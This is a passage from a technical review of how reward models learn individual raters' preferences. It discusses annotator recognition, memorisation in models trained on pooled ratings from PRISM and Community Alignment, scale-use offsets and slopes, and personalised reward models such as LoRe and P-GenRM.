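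Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied only on such markers. They removed everything in the embeddings that a linear model could predict from the 20 surface features, including length and hedging. With groups of 20 human answers, accuracy stayed at 98% on VariErr and 100% on R2, so recognition doesn't depend on those features alone. But the list covers only some of a person's wording, and a favourite phrase can leave traces in an embedding that a count of modal words doesn't capture. The same procedure reduced CAPO's advantage over ordinary adapters, especially on R2, so part of what CAPO adds is probably surface style.

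Hong and colleagues found separate evidence that the annotators reason differently. They had a trained student sort the VariErr explanations by type of reasoning. One annotator drew an inference from background knowledge in 30.3% of explanations, and another in 12.3%. The share of explanations that pointed to missing information ranged from 28.2% to 44.4% across annotators. For example, one premise describes an author who started with hunches about what goes wrong in agencies and what evidence would support or contradict them. Three annotators thought it unclear whether the hunches were realistic. The fourth inferred from the mention of evidence that the hunches could be realistic, and chose the label "contradiction".

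Such differences affect both the decision and how someone describes it. However, the student judged the reasoning from the written text, so an annotator who habitually writes "not mentioned" may appear to reason from missing information more often than they do. The categories also overlap with the labels, since most explanations about missing information accompany a neutral label. Rewriting every explanation in one style, then testing recognition among answers with the same label, would separate reasoning from wording more cleanly.

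## Reward models trained on pooled ratings: unseen raters and memorised data

Chen and colleagues told their models which annotator to imitate, but chatbot developers usually pool every rater's comparisons without IDs and train a single reward model on them. If such a model has still learned its raters' habits, it should predict their choices better than the choices of raters whose data it wasn't trained on.

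### Holding out a fifth of the labellers

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of labellers it had not been trained on. They split their labellers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was held out once. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) for those held out.

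In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues give 69.6% for the held-out labellers and call it a small decrease. An appendix swaps this figure with the 72.4% for the labellers whose ratings the model was trained on, evidently by mistake, since that order would make the change an increase. The appendix also describes both figures as validation accuracies, so the 72.4% presumably refers to new comparisons by those labellers, not to comparisons the model had already seen.

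Rotating the groups removes a problem that made Geva and colleagues' results hard to interpret. A group whose comparisons are unusually hard lowers both averages, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. Both averages come from the same models, so the amount of training data can't explain a difference between them.

The training procedure gave the reward model little opportunity to memorise individual comparisons. Each labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together, and they stopped after one pass because further passes quickly made the model worse on new data.

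### What a gap of about three points can mean

The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any model can do without knowing who is rating. Suppose that a share *a* of labellers prefer the more popular response in a pair. The best such a model can do is to pick that response, and it will be right with probability *a*. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability:

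a² + (1 − a)²

If every pair divided people equally, 72.6% agreement would imply that *a* is 83.6%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the average *a* would be 72.6%. The ceiling is somewhere between these figures. (It is approximate, because labellers could also rank responses as tied, and the paper doesn't explain how ties count towards agreement.)

The model's accuracy for familiar labellers, 72.4%, is at the bottom of this range. It predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have, so it could have reached this accuracy without learning anything about individuals. Its accuracy was 22.4 percentage points above chance for familiar labellers and 19.6 points above chance for new ones, so about an eighth of its advantage over guessing did not carry over to new labellers.

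Even that eighth doesn't require the model to recognise anyone. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts, so most of the text reveals little about who ranked the responses. But a group that makes up a quarter of the training data can change the outcome of close decisions in its own favour. Suppose that on 30% of comparisons each group leans 75–25 towards one of the responses, independently of the other groups. A model that follows the majority of its four training groups, and breaks ties at random, would agree with any one of them 69% of the time and with the fifth group 50% of the time. It would then be about nine percentage points more accurate for a training group than for the fifth group on those comparisons, and nearly three points more accurate overall.

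Timing could also have contributed, because Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project. If some annotators worked mostly early and others mostly late, the groups differed partly in what they had been told to value.

On the other hand, the labellers were more alike than most groups of raters. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly on how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a loose cutoff of 75% agreement, and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. The gap was three points between members of this team, but it could be much larger for people outside it. In the appendix, Ouyang and colleagues conclude only that the models generalise to new labellers from the same set.

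Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of people without giving them the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did, and its members agreed with each other slightly more, 77.3% of the time. But this test compared InstructGPT with a much less helpful model, so the reward model could have absorbed a good deal of its raters' taste without changing which one people preferred.

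### Datasets in which raters write the prompts

A pooled model has more information about raters when they write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM. *PEBS* (2026), which is mainly about adjusting reward scores to individual raters, includes a pooled model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1,113 PRISM participants. It predicted a modest 64.0% of the choices of another 278 participants, about three points more than a model with 0.5 billion parameters. That figure alone doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost because the raters were new.

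Community Alignment contains much more data per person, and its raters also wrote most of their own prompts.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

To build Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. At each turn, the annotator picked the best of four responses. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

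The responses in Community Alignment differ from PRISM's in a way that affects what a model can learn about raters. People can show a difference in taste only if the responses they compare differ in that respect. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts, on average only 15% of sets of four responses included one that expressed traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they instead asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. They used this method for Community Alignment, adding one ordinary response to the set in the opening turn.

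Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an artificial rater. For each of PRISM's opening prompts, it chose the response that best fitted one kind of value, such as traditional or secular, and they fine-tuned language models on these choices. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untuned ones about as often as expected by chance. With the more diverse responses, they did so in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. So when a dataset's responses are too similar, a rater's choices may reveal almost nothing about even a fixed and simple preference.

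### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used both datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* to study what reward models trained on pooled ratings retain from their training data. From PRISM they took 57,900 pairs of responses rated by about 1,400 people. From Community Alignment they took 137,000 pairs rated by about 770 people, all of whom wrote in English and lived in India or the United States.

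Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the difference that training on a pair makes to the model's prediction for that pair:

CM = E[p(chosen preferred to rejected) | pair in training] − E[p(chosen preferred to rejected) | pair held out]

p is the Bradley-Terry probability the model gives the rater's actual choice, and E is an average over models trained on different subsets of the data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models per dataset, all based on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. If the 20 models gave the rater's choice an average probability of 0.9 and the other five gave it 0.6, the pair's score would be 0.3.

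The difference alone would be misleading, because a pair that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 also scores 0.3, although the model still can't predict it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed the two averages separately as well. Most pairs had high values for both, so the models would have predicted the choice correctly anyway. Pairs with high memorisation scores were rare.

The researchers trained for three passes over the data to bring out memorisation, although accuracy on held-out raters was best after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment by the end of training. A developer who stopped after one pass, as OpenAI did, would probably see less memorisation. But the setup may also understate memorisation, because the researchers trained small adapters instead of all the model's weights, and most earlier studies found less memorisation with adapters.

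### Memory of a pair or knowledge of its rater

Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users. When a pair was missing from training, so was everything else from the person who had rated it. This stops a rater's preferences from leaking into the held-out results, but it means that the score combines two effects. Write A for the model's average probability when it has trained on the pair and on the rater's other pairs, B when it has trained only on the rater's other pairs, and C when it has trained on neither. Then:

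CM = A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B measures how much the model remembers the pair itself. B − C measures how much it gained from the rest of that person's data, including any knowledge of the person's habits. Verhoeven and colleagues measured A and C, but not B. The InstructGPT test measured the equivalent of B − C for accuracy, and the difference averaged about three percentage points across all raters.

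An appendix on how the researchers divided the data addresses a different problem. If two people were always left out of the same training sets, the effect of losing one could not be distinguished from the effect of losing the other. The researchers therefore searched for an assignment in which any two people were held out together at most three times out of five. This does not separate a comparison pair from the person who rated it.

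They acknowledge the problem among the study's limitations. They argue that differences between users are not driving the results, because memorisation scores vary much more within one person's pairs than between people, but they give no figures for this. The argument also applies only to habits that affect all of a person's pairs equally. If a rater likes short answers, for example, knowing this helps a model only when one response is shorter than the other. That rater's memorisation scores would therefore vary widely from pair to pair even if all the benefit came from knowing the rater. Noise also adds to the variation within each person's scores, because C is an average over only five models.

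Measuring B would require training another set of models with some of a rater's conversations left out. Whole conversations would have to be left out, because pairs from the same turn share responses and later turns repeat the earlier text. Community Alignment's shared prompts would also allow a check of whether a model recognises raters by their writing. If it does, training on a person's other conversations should help more on prompts that the person wrote than on opening prompts that everyone received.

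### What predicts memorisation

To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair with a large set of features, such as the rater's age and education and the difference in length between the responses. The reward models never saw the raters' personal details. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these features. It explained 39% of the variation in the scores on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

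They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, to measure how much each block of features contributed. The table gives the average size of each block's contribution, ignoring whether it was positive or negative.

| Features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which language models wrote the responses | 0.45 | (one model wrote them all) |
| User margin (how strongly people preferred the chosen response) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
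| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.19 |

On PRISM, the reward models' predictions depended most on which language model had written each response. The opening responses came from 21 language models, each with its own style, and the reward models consistently scored some of these language models higher than others, in nearly the same order as the participants did. When a rater preferred a response from a generally unpopular language model, the reward models predicted this fairly well if they had trained on the pair and badly if they had not, because they had learned the general ranking and memorised the exceptions in their training data.

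The general ranking reflects a taste that raters share, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A rater who regularly goes against the ranking has an idiosyncrasy, but exceptions to the ranking can also come from one bad answer by a popular model or a slip of the slider. The results don't show whether the memorised exceptions come mostly from particular raters.

### Strong preferences and divided raters

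The user margin in PRISM is the difference between a rater's scores for the two responses. When the margin was larger, the reward models were much more accurate on pairs they had trained on, but hardly more accurate on held-out pairs, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

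Differences in how raters use the scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone with a steep rater slope, who spreads scores from 1 to 100, produces large margins even for mild preferences, while a cautious rater produces small margins even for strong ones. A large margin is therefore weak evidence that other people would find the choice obvious, and it shouldn't help much with unseen raters. The training objective for PRISM also included the margin, so the margin was bound to be linked to some degree with the fit to the training data.

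Community Alignment records only which response each person chose. There, the researchers estimated the margin from prompts that several people had answered, by measuring how far those people agreed. Here the link with memorisation partly follows from simple arithmetic. If nine people out of ten choose response A over response B, a pooled model's best prediction for A is 0.9 for all ten of them, and the average probability it gives to people's actual choices is:

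0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If raters split six to four, the average is 0.52. The model will therefore perform worse on training data where raters disagree, however much capacity it has, but this doesn't necessarily mean it allocated its memory badly.

The researchers found a similar pattern on PRISM with a different method, a sparse autoencoder, which is a network used to find a small set of recurring differences between chosen and rejected responses. The reward models predicted some pairs only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on them, and these pairs often involved controversial political topics on which the better response depends on the rater's views. Rater-content interactions should be strongest on these topics. If a model had inferred its raters' politics from their prompts, it should have fitted their choices better than this, at least for the raters it had trained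 on.

In PRISM, by contrast, many of the most strongly memorised pairs were ones where the rater had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word. The reward models generally gave higher scores to longer and more complex responses, so they could predict these choices only by memorising them. Many of these pairs could come from a few people who like short answers, or the pairs could be scattered across all the participants.

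### A second wave of recruits

On PRISM, 77 features describing the raters did little to help the network predict memorisation scores. The network could have used such detailed profiles to identify individual raters, as Llama 3 apparently did in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. The small gain therefore suggests that memorisation in PRISM doesn't differ much from person to person.

On Community Alignment, background was the second most important block for memorisation and the most important for predicting how well the models did on held-out pairs. Most of its importance came from one group, people with at most a secondary education, who supplied about 22% of the pairs. The reward models predicted this group's choices less well than other people's even after training on them, and did worse still when the group was held out. The difference between the two conditions was therefore unusually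 large, which made the memorisation score unusually high.

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for an explanation in the prompts, but found no substantial difference in English proficiency or topics. Most of the group had joined the project in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. About 13% of the users in the sample came from that wave, and nearly all of them belonged to the group. The researchers concluded that the reward models were memorising a trait of these users through their prompts and preferences, and they list the recruitment wave among the dataset artefacts that reward models memorise.

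This is evidence about a recruited group, not yet about an individual, and even for the group it is weaker than it looks. Each model's training data left out only a fifth of the users, so when one member of the second wave was held out, roughly 80% of the others were normally still in training. If the model had learned habits that the whole wave shared, it could have applied them to the missing member, which would have raised its accuracy on held-out pairs and lowered the memorisation score. The high scores must therefore come from something that didn't carry over from one member to another.

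That could be individual habits, which would make the finding more relevant to idiosyncrasies than the researchers' interpretation does. It could also be noise. If a careless rater chooses almost at random, a model can predict only about 50% of the choices in advance, but it can memorise them and reach, say, 90%, for a score of 0.4. For a consistent rater, it might go from 70% to 95%, for a score of 0.25. The careless rater would get the higher memorisation score, even though the model had nothing to learn about that person. Noisy choices would also explain why the models did worse on this group even after training on its data.

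Asking some of these people to judge the same pairs twice would help separate the explanations, because habits, unlike momentary noise, recur. Researchers could also train models without anyone from the second wave and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from leaving out the same number of people from the first. If members of the second wave share habits that the models had learned, their ratings should become even harder to predict when all of them are left out.

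The other background features are difficult to interpret individually. Every user in the sample lived in either India or the United States, yet the analysis associates both countries with lower memorisation. Only the difference between the two countries' results has a clear meaning, and it is small. The education result doesn't have this problem because the less educated group differs sharply from the others.

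### A check with a larger model

Llama-3.2-1B is much smaller than the models developers normally use for this purpose, so Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. Each pair was in the training data of eight models and left out for the other two. Individual pairs' memorisation scores correlated strongly between the two model sizes. The larger model fitted its training data slightly better but was little better on unseen raters, so its memorisation scores were slightly higher. The blocks of features had nearly the same order of importance in both sizes.

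The researchers don't extend this conclusion to models with more than 10 billion parameters. Their detailed results for the larger model are for PRISM, where the rater's background mattered little at either size. The check therefore adds no support for the finding about the second wave of recruits, which comes from Community Alignment.

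## Reward models that are told who the rater is

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models could learn about their raters only from the prompts and the choices. Other researchers give the model each rater's ID, or some of the rater's earlier judgements, and check whether its predictions improve. The results are easy to misread because raters can differ in how they use a rating scale or in which responses they like. Only the second difference changes which of two responses they choose.

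### Why scale habits cancel in a comparison

Suppose that all raters agree on the quality of every response, r(y), but each rater h turns quality into a score differently:

score_h(y) = a_h · r(y) + b_h

Here b_h is the rater offset and a_h the rater slope. Take two responses of quality 1 and 2. A rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 60 scores them 70 and 80, and a rater with a slope of 30 and an offset of 5 scores them 35 and 65. Nobody could predict these scores without knowing the rater, but both raters prefer the second response. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

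score_h(y) − score_h(y′) = a_h · (r(y) − r(y′))

The offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. A positive slope can change the size of the difference but not its sign. A model that ranks responses by r(y) will therefore pick the same winner for every rater, and learning their slopes and offsets can't change how often it is right.

The slope can still improve the model's probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 57% chance of being chosen by a rater with a slope of 0.3, 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3. Log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, can therefore improve while pairwise accuracy stays the same.

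If r(y) is fixed, knowing the rater can raise pairwise accuracy only through rater-content interaction, meaning that raters prefer different responses. If the model learns r(y) at the same time, accuracy might rise even when all the raters agree, because allowing for careless raters' shallow slopes canّ help the model learn a better ranking for everyone.

### Estimating slopes and offsets

In *PEBS*, Raj fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored at least six responses. The line maps the pooled 7-billion-parameter reward model's rewards to the participant's scores, and Raj measured its slope and offset.

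A line through six scores is unreliable, so Raj moved each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters, a technique called shrinkage:

estimate = ω · (rater's own value) + (1 − ω) · (average value), where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the sampling variance of one rater's own estimate. For PRISM's offsets, τ² is 115.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so V is 23.5²/n for a rater with n scores. With six scores, ω is 0.56, and with 40 it is 0.89. If a rater's own offset is 20 points above average, the method treats it as 11 points above in the first case and 18 in the second.

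The table shows the root-mean-square error when predicting scores that were left out of the fitting.

| Method | Error in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

These tests left out scores at random, so the fitting data usually included other scores from the same conversation. When Raj left out whole conversations, the reduction was 5.88%. Nearly a third of the gain therefore depended on other scores from the same conversation, which shared a topic and usually a chatbot. Shrinkage improved predictions for 72% of the raters and worsened them for the rest.

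As expected from the cancellation argument, pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with or without the correction. One rater's slope was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the result. Log-loss improved by 5.7% on average, though it barely changed for the typical pair. Unusual slopes must be responsible for the improvement, because offsets cancel in log-loss too. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

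Raters can disagree even when their slopes are positive, and about a third of their choices went against the reward model's ranking. A slope is an average over everything a person scored, so someone can share the general ranking and still depart from it on, say, political questions. Some of the disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such noise is.

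### The gain that survives shuffling

On PRISM, Raj found that correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information about the responses.

With shuffled rewards, the method can learn only a rater's average score. Most of the improvement on PRISM therefore comes from knowing that some people give high scores and others low ones. That improvement requires neither knowledge of anyone's taste nor a working reward model. Deng and colleagues similarly found that much of the benefit of knowing the annotator came from how often that person used each label.

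A high average may not mean that a PRISM rater is generous, because people wrote their own prompts and scored different responses. Someone who asks questions that chatbots answer well will also give high scores. Raj's test on PluriHarms avoids this problem, because 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Shrinkage reduced the error there by 9.66%, so people do use the scale differently when they judge the same material. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so the breakdown on PRISM may not apply to other datasets.

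Demographics explained almost none of the variation in the raters' slopes and offsets. Raj compared both with the raters' age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset was significant after a correction for multiple tests, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

In *PEBS*, Raj relabeled PRISM's pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new models on them, which raised pairwise accuracy on unseen raters by 9 points for one model and 13 for another. This seems to contradict the cancellation argument. But the gain probably came from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's consistent ones, not from information about the raters, because with positive slopes the corrected rewards pick the same winner in each pair as the uncorrected ones.

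### Shared features and personal weights

To predict differences in taste, a model needs a reward that can rank responses differently for different people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed this one:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = Σ_k w_hk φ_k(x, y)

The features φ describe a prompt x and a response y, and are the same for all raters. The weights w_h show how much rater h likes or dislikes each feature. The model learns the features and weights together from comparisons marked with rater IDs, so nobody has to specify the features. Suppose a single feature marks the longer of two responses. Of the hypothetical raters in the first section, A, who usually picks the longer response, would have a weight of 2.2, and B, who usually picks the shorter one, would have a weight of −0.8. Because these weights have opposite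 signs, no positive slope can turn one into the other. If all raters had the same weights, the model would be an ordinary pooled reward model.

For a new rater, Barreto and colleagues keep the features fixed and choose the weights that make that rater's comparisons most probable. This is a logistic regression with few unknowns, so a few dozen comparisons can be enough.

Telling a reward model who the rater is can raise its maximum accuracy only if some raters usually pick one response and others usually pick the other. If half of the raters pick response y 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, a model can reach only 50% accuracy without the rater's identity, but 90% with it. If the two halves pick y 90% and 60% of the time, the best prediction is y for every rater, so the maximum accuracy is 75% either way.

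### Many raters or many labels

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how well a model's loss on its training data reflects its loss on the whole population of raters. The answer depends on how the labels are spread across people. Suppose that m randomly chosen raters each label n comparisons, and that the loss on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. One rater's average loss varies for two reasons. Some raters are harder to predict than others, which contributes a variance B. The average also depends on which of the rater's comparisons are in the sample, and this contributes W/n, where W is the typical variance within one rater's comparisons. Averaging over m independent raters divides both parts by m:

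variance of the average loss = B/m + W/(mn)

The table uses B = 0.04 and W = 0.2 to compare two ways of collecting 5,000 labels.

| Raters | Labels from each | B/m | W/(mn) | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.00004 | 0.00804 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 |

The variance is 67 times as large with five raters, and collecting more labels from them would hardly reduce it, because it would never fall below 0.008.

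Barreto and colleagues turn this variance into a guarantee. For any given model, the gap between the training loss and the population loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(B + W/n))], where g = ln(2/δ)

At 95% confidence, the limit is 0.03 with 500 raters but 0.59 with five, which guarantees very little for a loss that can't exceed 1. A dataset such as CommonsenseQA, where five people wrote most of the questions, therefore has a weakness that you can't see from its total number of examples.

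According to the formula, a fixed number of labels should come from as many people as possible, with one label from each. But the formula takes the model as given, and one comparison is far too little to learn a person's weights. A developer who wants both broad coverage and personal weights has to compromise between more raters and more labels per rater. If the raters all agree, telling them apart has no benefit, and the more flexible model may need more data to do as well as one that treats them alike.

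### Tests with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their model with simulated raters on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of responses. Every rater liked or disliked each of 13 features that a program could compute, such as length and the number of adverbs, and always chose the response with the higher total score across them. The reward model, based on the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B, was given the choices but not the features.

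Accuracy on 500 new simulated raters rose with the number of raters in the training data, as the theory predicts. After adapting to ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

The researchers also refitted the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the same ten comparisons, but the refitted model did no better than the unadapted one. The pooled model's features apparently didn't capture what distinguished these raters. If as many raters like long responses as dislike them, length doesn't help predict the average choice, so training doesn't favour a feature for it. But the prompts in this test contained no clues to who was judging, and a pooled model might retain more about raters who write their own prompts.

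The simulated raters suit the method because they follow exactly the formula the model assumes and never contradict themselves. In a second set of experiments, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a dataset called PersonalLLM. They removed the pairs on which nearly all raters agreed, held out one rater at a time and adapted their model to it with 50 comparisons. Their model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. The reward models were trained on real people's preferences, but each reflects an average over many people, so neither set of experiments tests the method on an individual human rater.

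### The same design with human raters

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same combination of shared features and personal weights in *LoRe*, and tested it on human raters. They split 1,286 PRISM participants equally into training raters and new raters, and used an average of about four comparisons from each person for fitting. They also used 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Twenty supplied 150 training comparisons each, and the other 20 supplied 50 each for adaptation.

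The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. VPL and PAL are earlier personalised reward models. VPL condenses a person's past comparisons into a vector, and PAL describes a person as a mixture of typical raters.

| Model | PRISM, training raters | PRISM, new raters | Reddit, training raters | Reddit, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
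| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

On PRISM, PAL beat the pooled model by almost seven points for people in its training data. For new people, it scored two points lower than the pooled model, even though it could adapt to their comparisons too.

LoRe's ten-point advantage on new PRISM raters is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person. Four choices between two options have only 16 possible outcomes, which isn't much to learn a person's taste from. On Reddit, with 50 comparisons from each new worker, the advantage was 2.4 points. PRISM's participants may differ more in taste than the Reddit workers did.

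LoRe's weights may also partly describe what people ask about. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar model, points out that PRISM's users don't share prompts. If one person often asks for medical advice, a model may learn that this person likes caution, even though everyone would want caution in those answers. The weight would then improve predictions on the person's other medical questions without capturing anything idiosyncratic.

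Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) still use the design in *One Adapts to Any*. They train the starting values of the weights so that a few steps of fitting are enough for a new person, and they give extra influence to raters whose preferences are hard to learn.

### Describing the rater in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weights with a written description of the user. The system shows a language model some of a user's past comparisons and asks it to guess which response the user preferred, and why. It discards the explanations behind wrong guesses and keeps the set of remaining explanations that best predicts the same user's other choices. The language model writes a short persona from that set, and the system then selects a few of the user's past choices to accompany the persona as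 examples.

They tested this on 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model had rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. This selection makes the choices harder to predict, but it should favour models that have information about the user.

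The table gives pairwise accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A "prompted judge" is a language model that picks the better response without any training on the data.

| Model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Prompted judge | Demographics | Not available | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge | Persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
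| Trained reward model | None | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained reward model | Persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

Personas and examples clearly helped the prompted judge on Chatbot Arena and helped a little on PRISM. But a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons did much better than the prompted judge even without information about the user, and adding that information changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. The result was the same for a 70-billion-parameter model, where adding the information moved accuracy from 71.5% to 72.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 63.5% to 63.4% on PRISM.

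Knowing the user could still be useful to a trained model. Ryan and colleagues trained the reward model on everything except the test comparisons, including other comparisons by the test users. The model may already have learned some of those users' habits, so a persona would have added little. Training it only on other people's comparisons would test this.

The personas may also have been too general. PRISM's participants had written down what they wanted from an AI system, and Ryan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each persona strongly matched the person's statement. For personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, the match rate was 56%, compared with 46% to 47% when the personas were paired with random participants.

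### A later test on the same users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains on the same two sets of users. Its 8-billion-parameter model reads a user's past comparisons, writes a persona and a weighted list of criteria for the prompt, and scores each response against the criteria. Its accuracy was 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for the paper's pooled reward model. The standard errors were about two points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 on PRISM. Averaging 16 sets of scores for the user and eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%.

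P-GenRM differs from the pooled model in more than knowing the user. It also reasons in words before scoring, and its training includes reinforcement learning. After only the first stage of training, it had the same kind of information about users but scored 66.8% and 57.1%, below the pooled model on both datasets. The later stages therefore account for much of its success, and they might also have helped a model that knew nothing about the user.

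A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues better isolates the effect of information about the rater. They prompted OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, to judge a sample of PRISM comparisons and varied only the details the prompt gave about the rater.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The rater's self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| How important the rater considers qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
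| A persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
| How the rater wants an AI system to behave | 64.2% |
| The persona, the wanted behaviour and the important qualities | 66.2% |

By the cancellation argument, a gain of nearly four points can't come from offsets or positive slopes. It suggests that PRISM's raters differ in taste and that their own statements reveal part of the difference. Some of the gain could still come from the extra reasoning o3 does about the user when it writes a persona before scoring the responses.

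### Giving the model the wrong person

Another way to test whether a model uses information about a person is to substitute someone else's. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so it clearly depends on the user's own history. But the drop overstates how much the right history helps, because the wrong histories misled the model, leaving its 57.7% well below the pooled model's 63.3%.

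Romanova, Kiselev and Platonov (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured a similar exaggeration for models that sort news articles into categories. A user's history improved accuracy by 2.3 points over a model trained without histories. Taking the history away from a model trained with it made the benefit appear to be 4.8 points.

Replacing a user's history with a random user's also changes the subject matter. In the same study, category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between the two histories. For comparisons of chatbot responses, a fairer substitute would be the history of someone who had asked about similar things.

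Some personalised reward models perform almost the same when each user's fitted weights or past comparisons are replaced with someone else's. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a test of LoRe, VPL, PAL and other models on XRec, a benchmark for explaining why a user would like a recommended item. Each model chose the best of 64 generated explanations, and ROUGE-L measured how closely the chosen one's wording matched a reference explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The substitution changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so the models made hardly any use of their user-specific settings on this task. The same substitution on PRISM would show how much of LoRe's ten-point gain depends on having the right person's weights.

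Whether a model has trained on the user also matters. In the news experiment, a user's own history outperformed a similar user's by 3.2 points for users whose data was in the training set. For new users, the advantage was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

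## Whether models tuned to one person's ratings please that person

A reward model can predict a rater's recorded choices better when it has information about the rater, but that doesn't prove the rater would like a chatbot trained on those choices. Researchers usually check this with simulated users, but for PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues went back to the raters. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

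### The four chatbots

| Chatbot | Training on PRISM ratings | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | None |
| Prompted | None | A description in the prompt |
| Pooled | Everyone's | None |
| Personalised | Everyone's | An embedding learned from the participant's own ratings |

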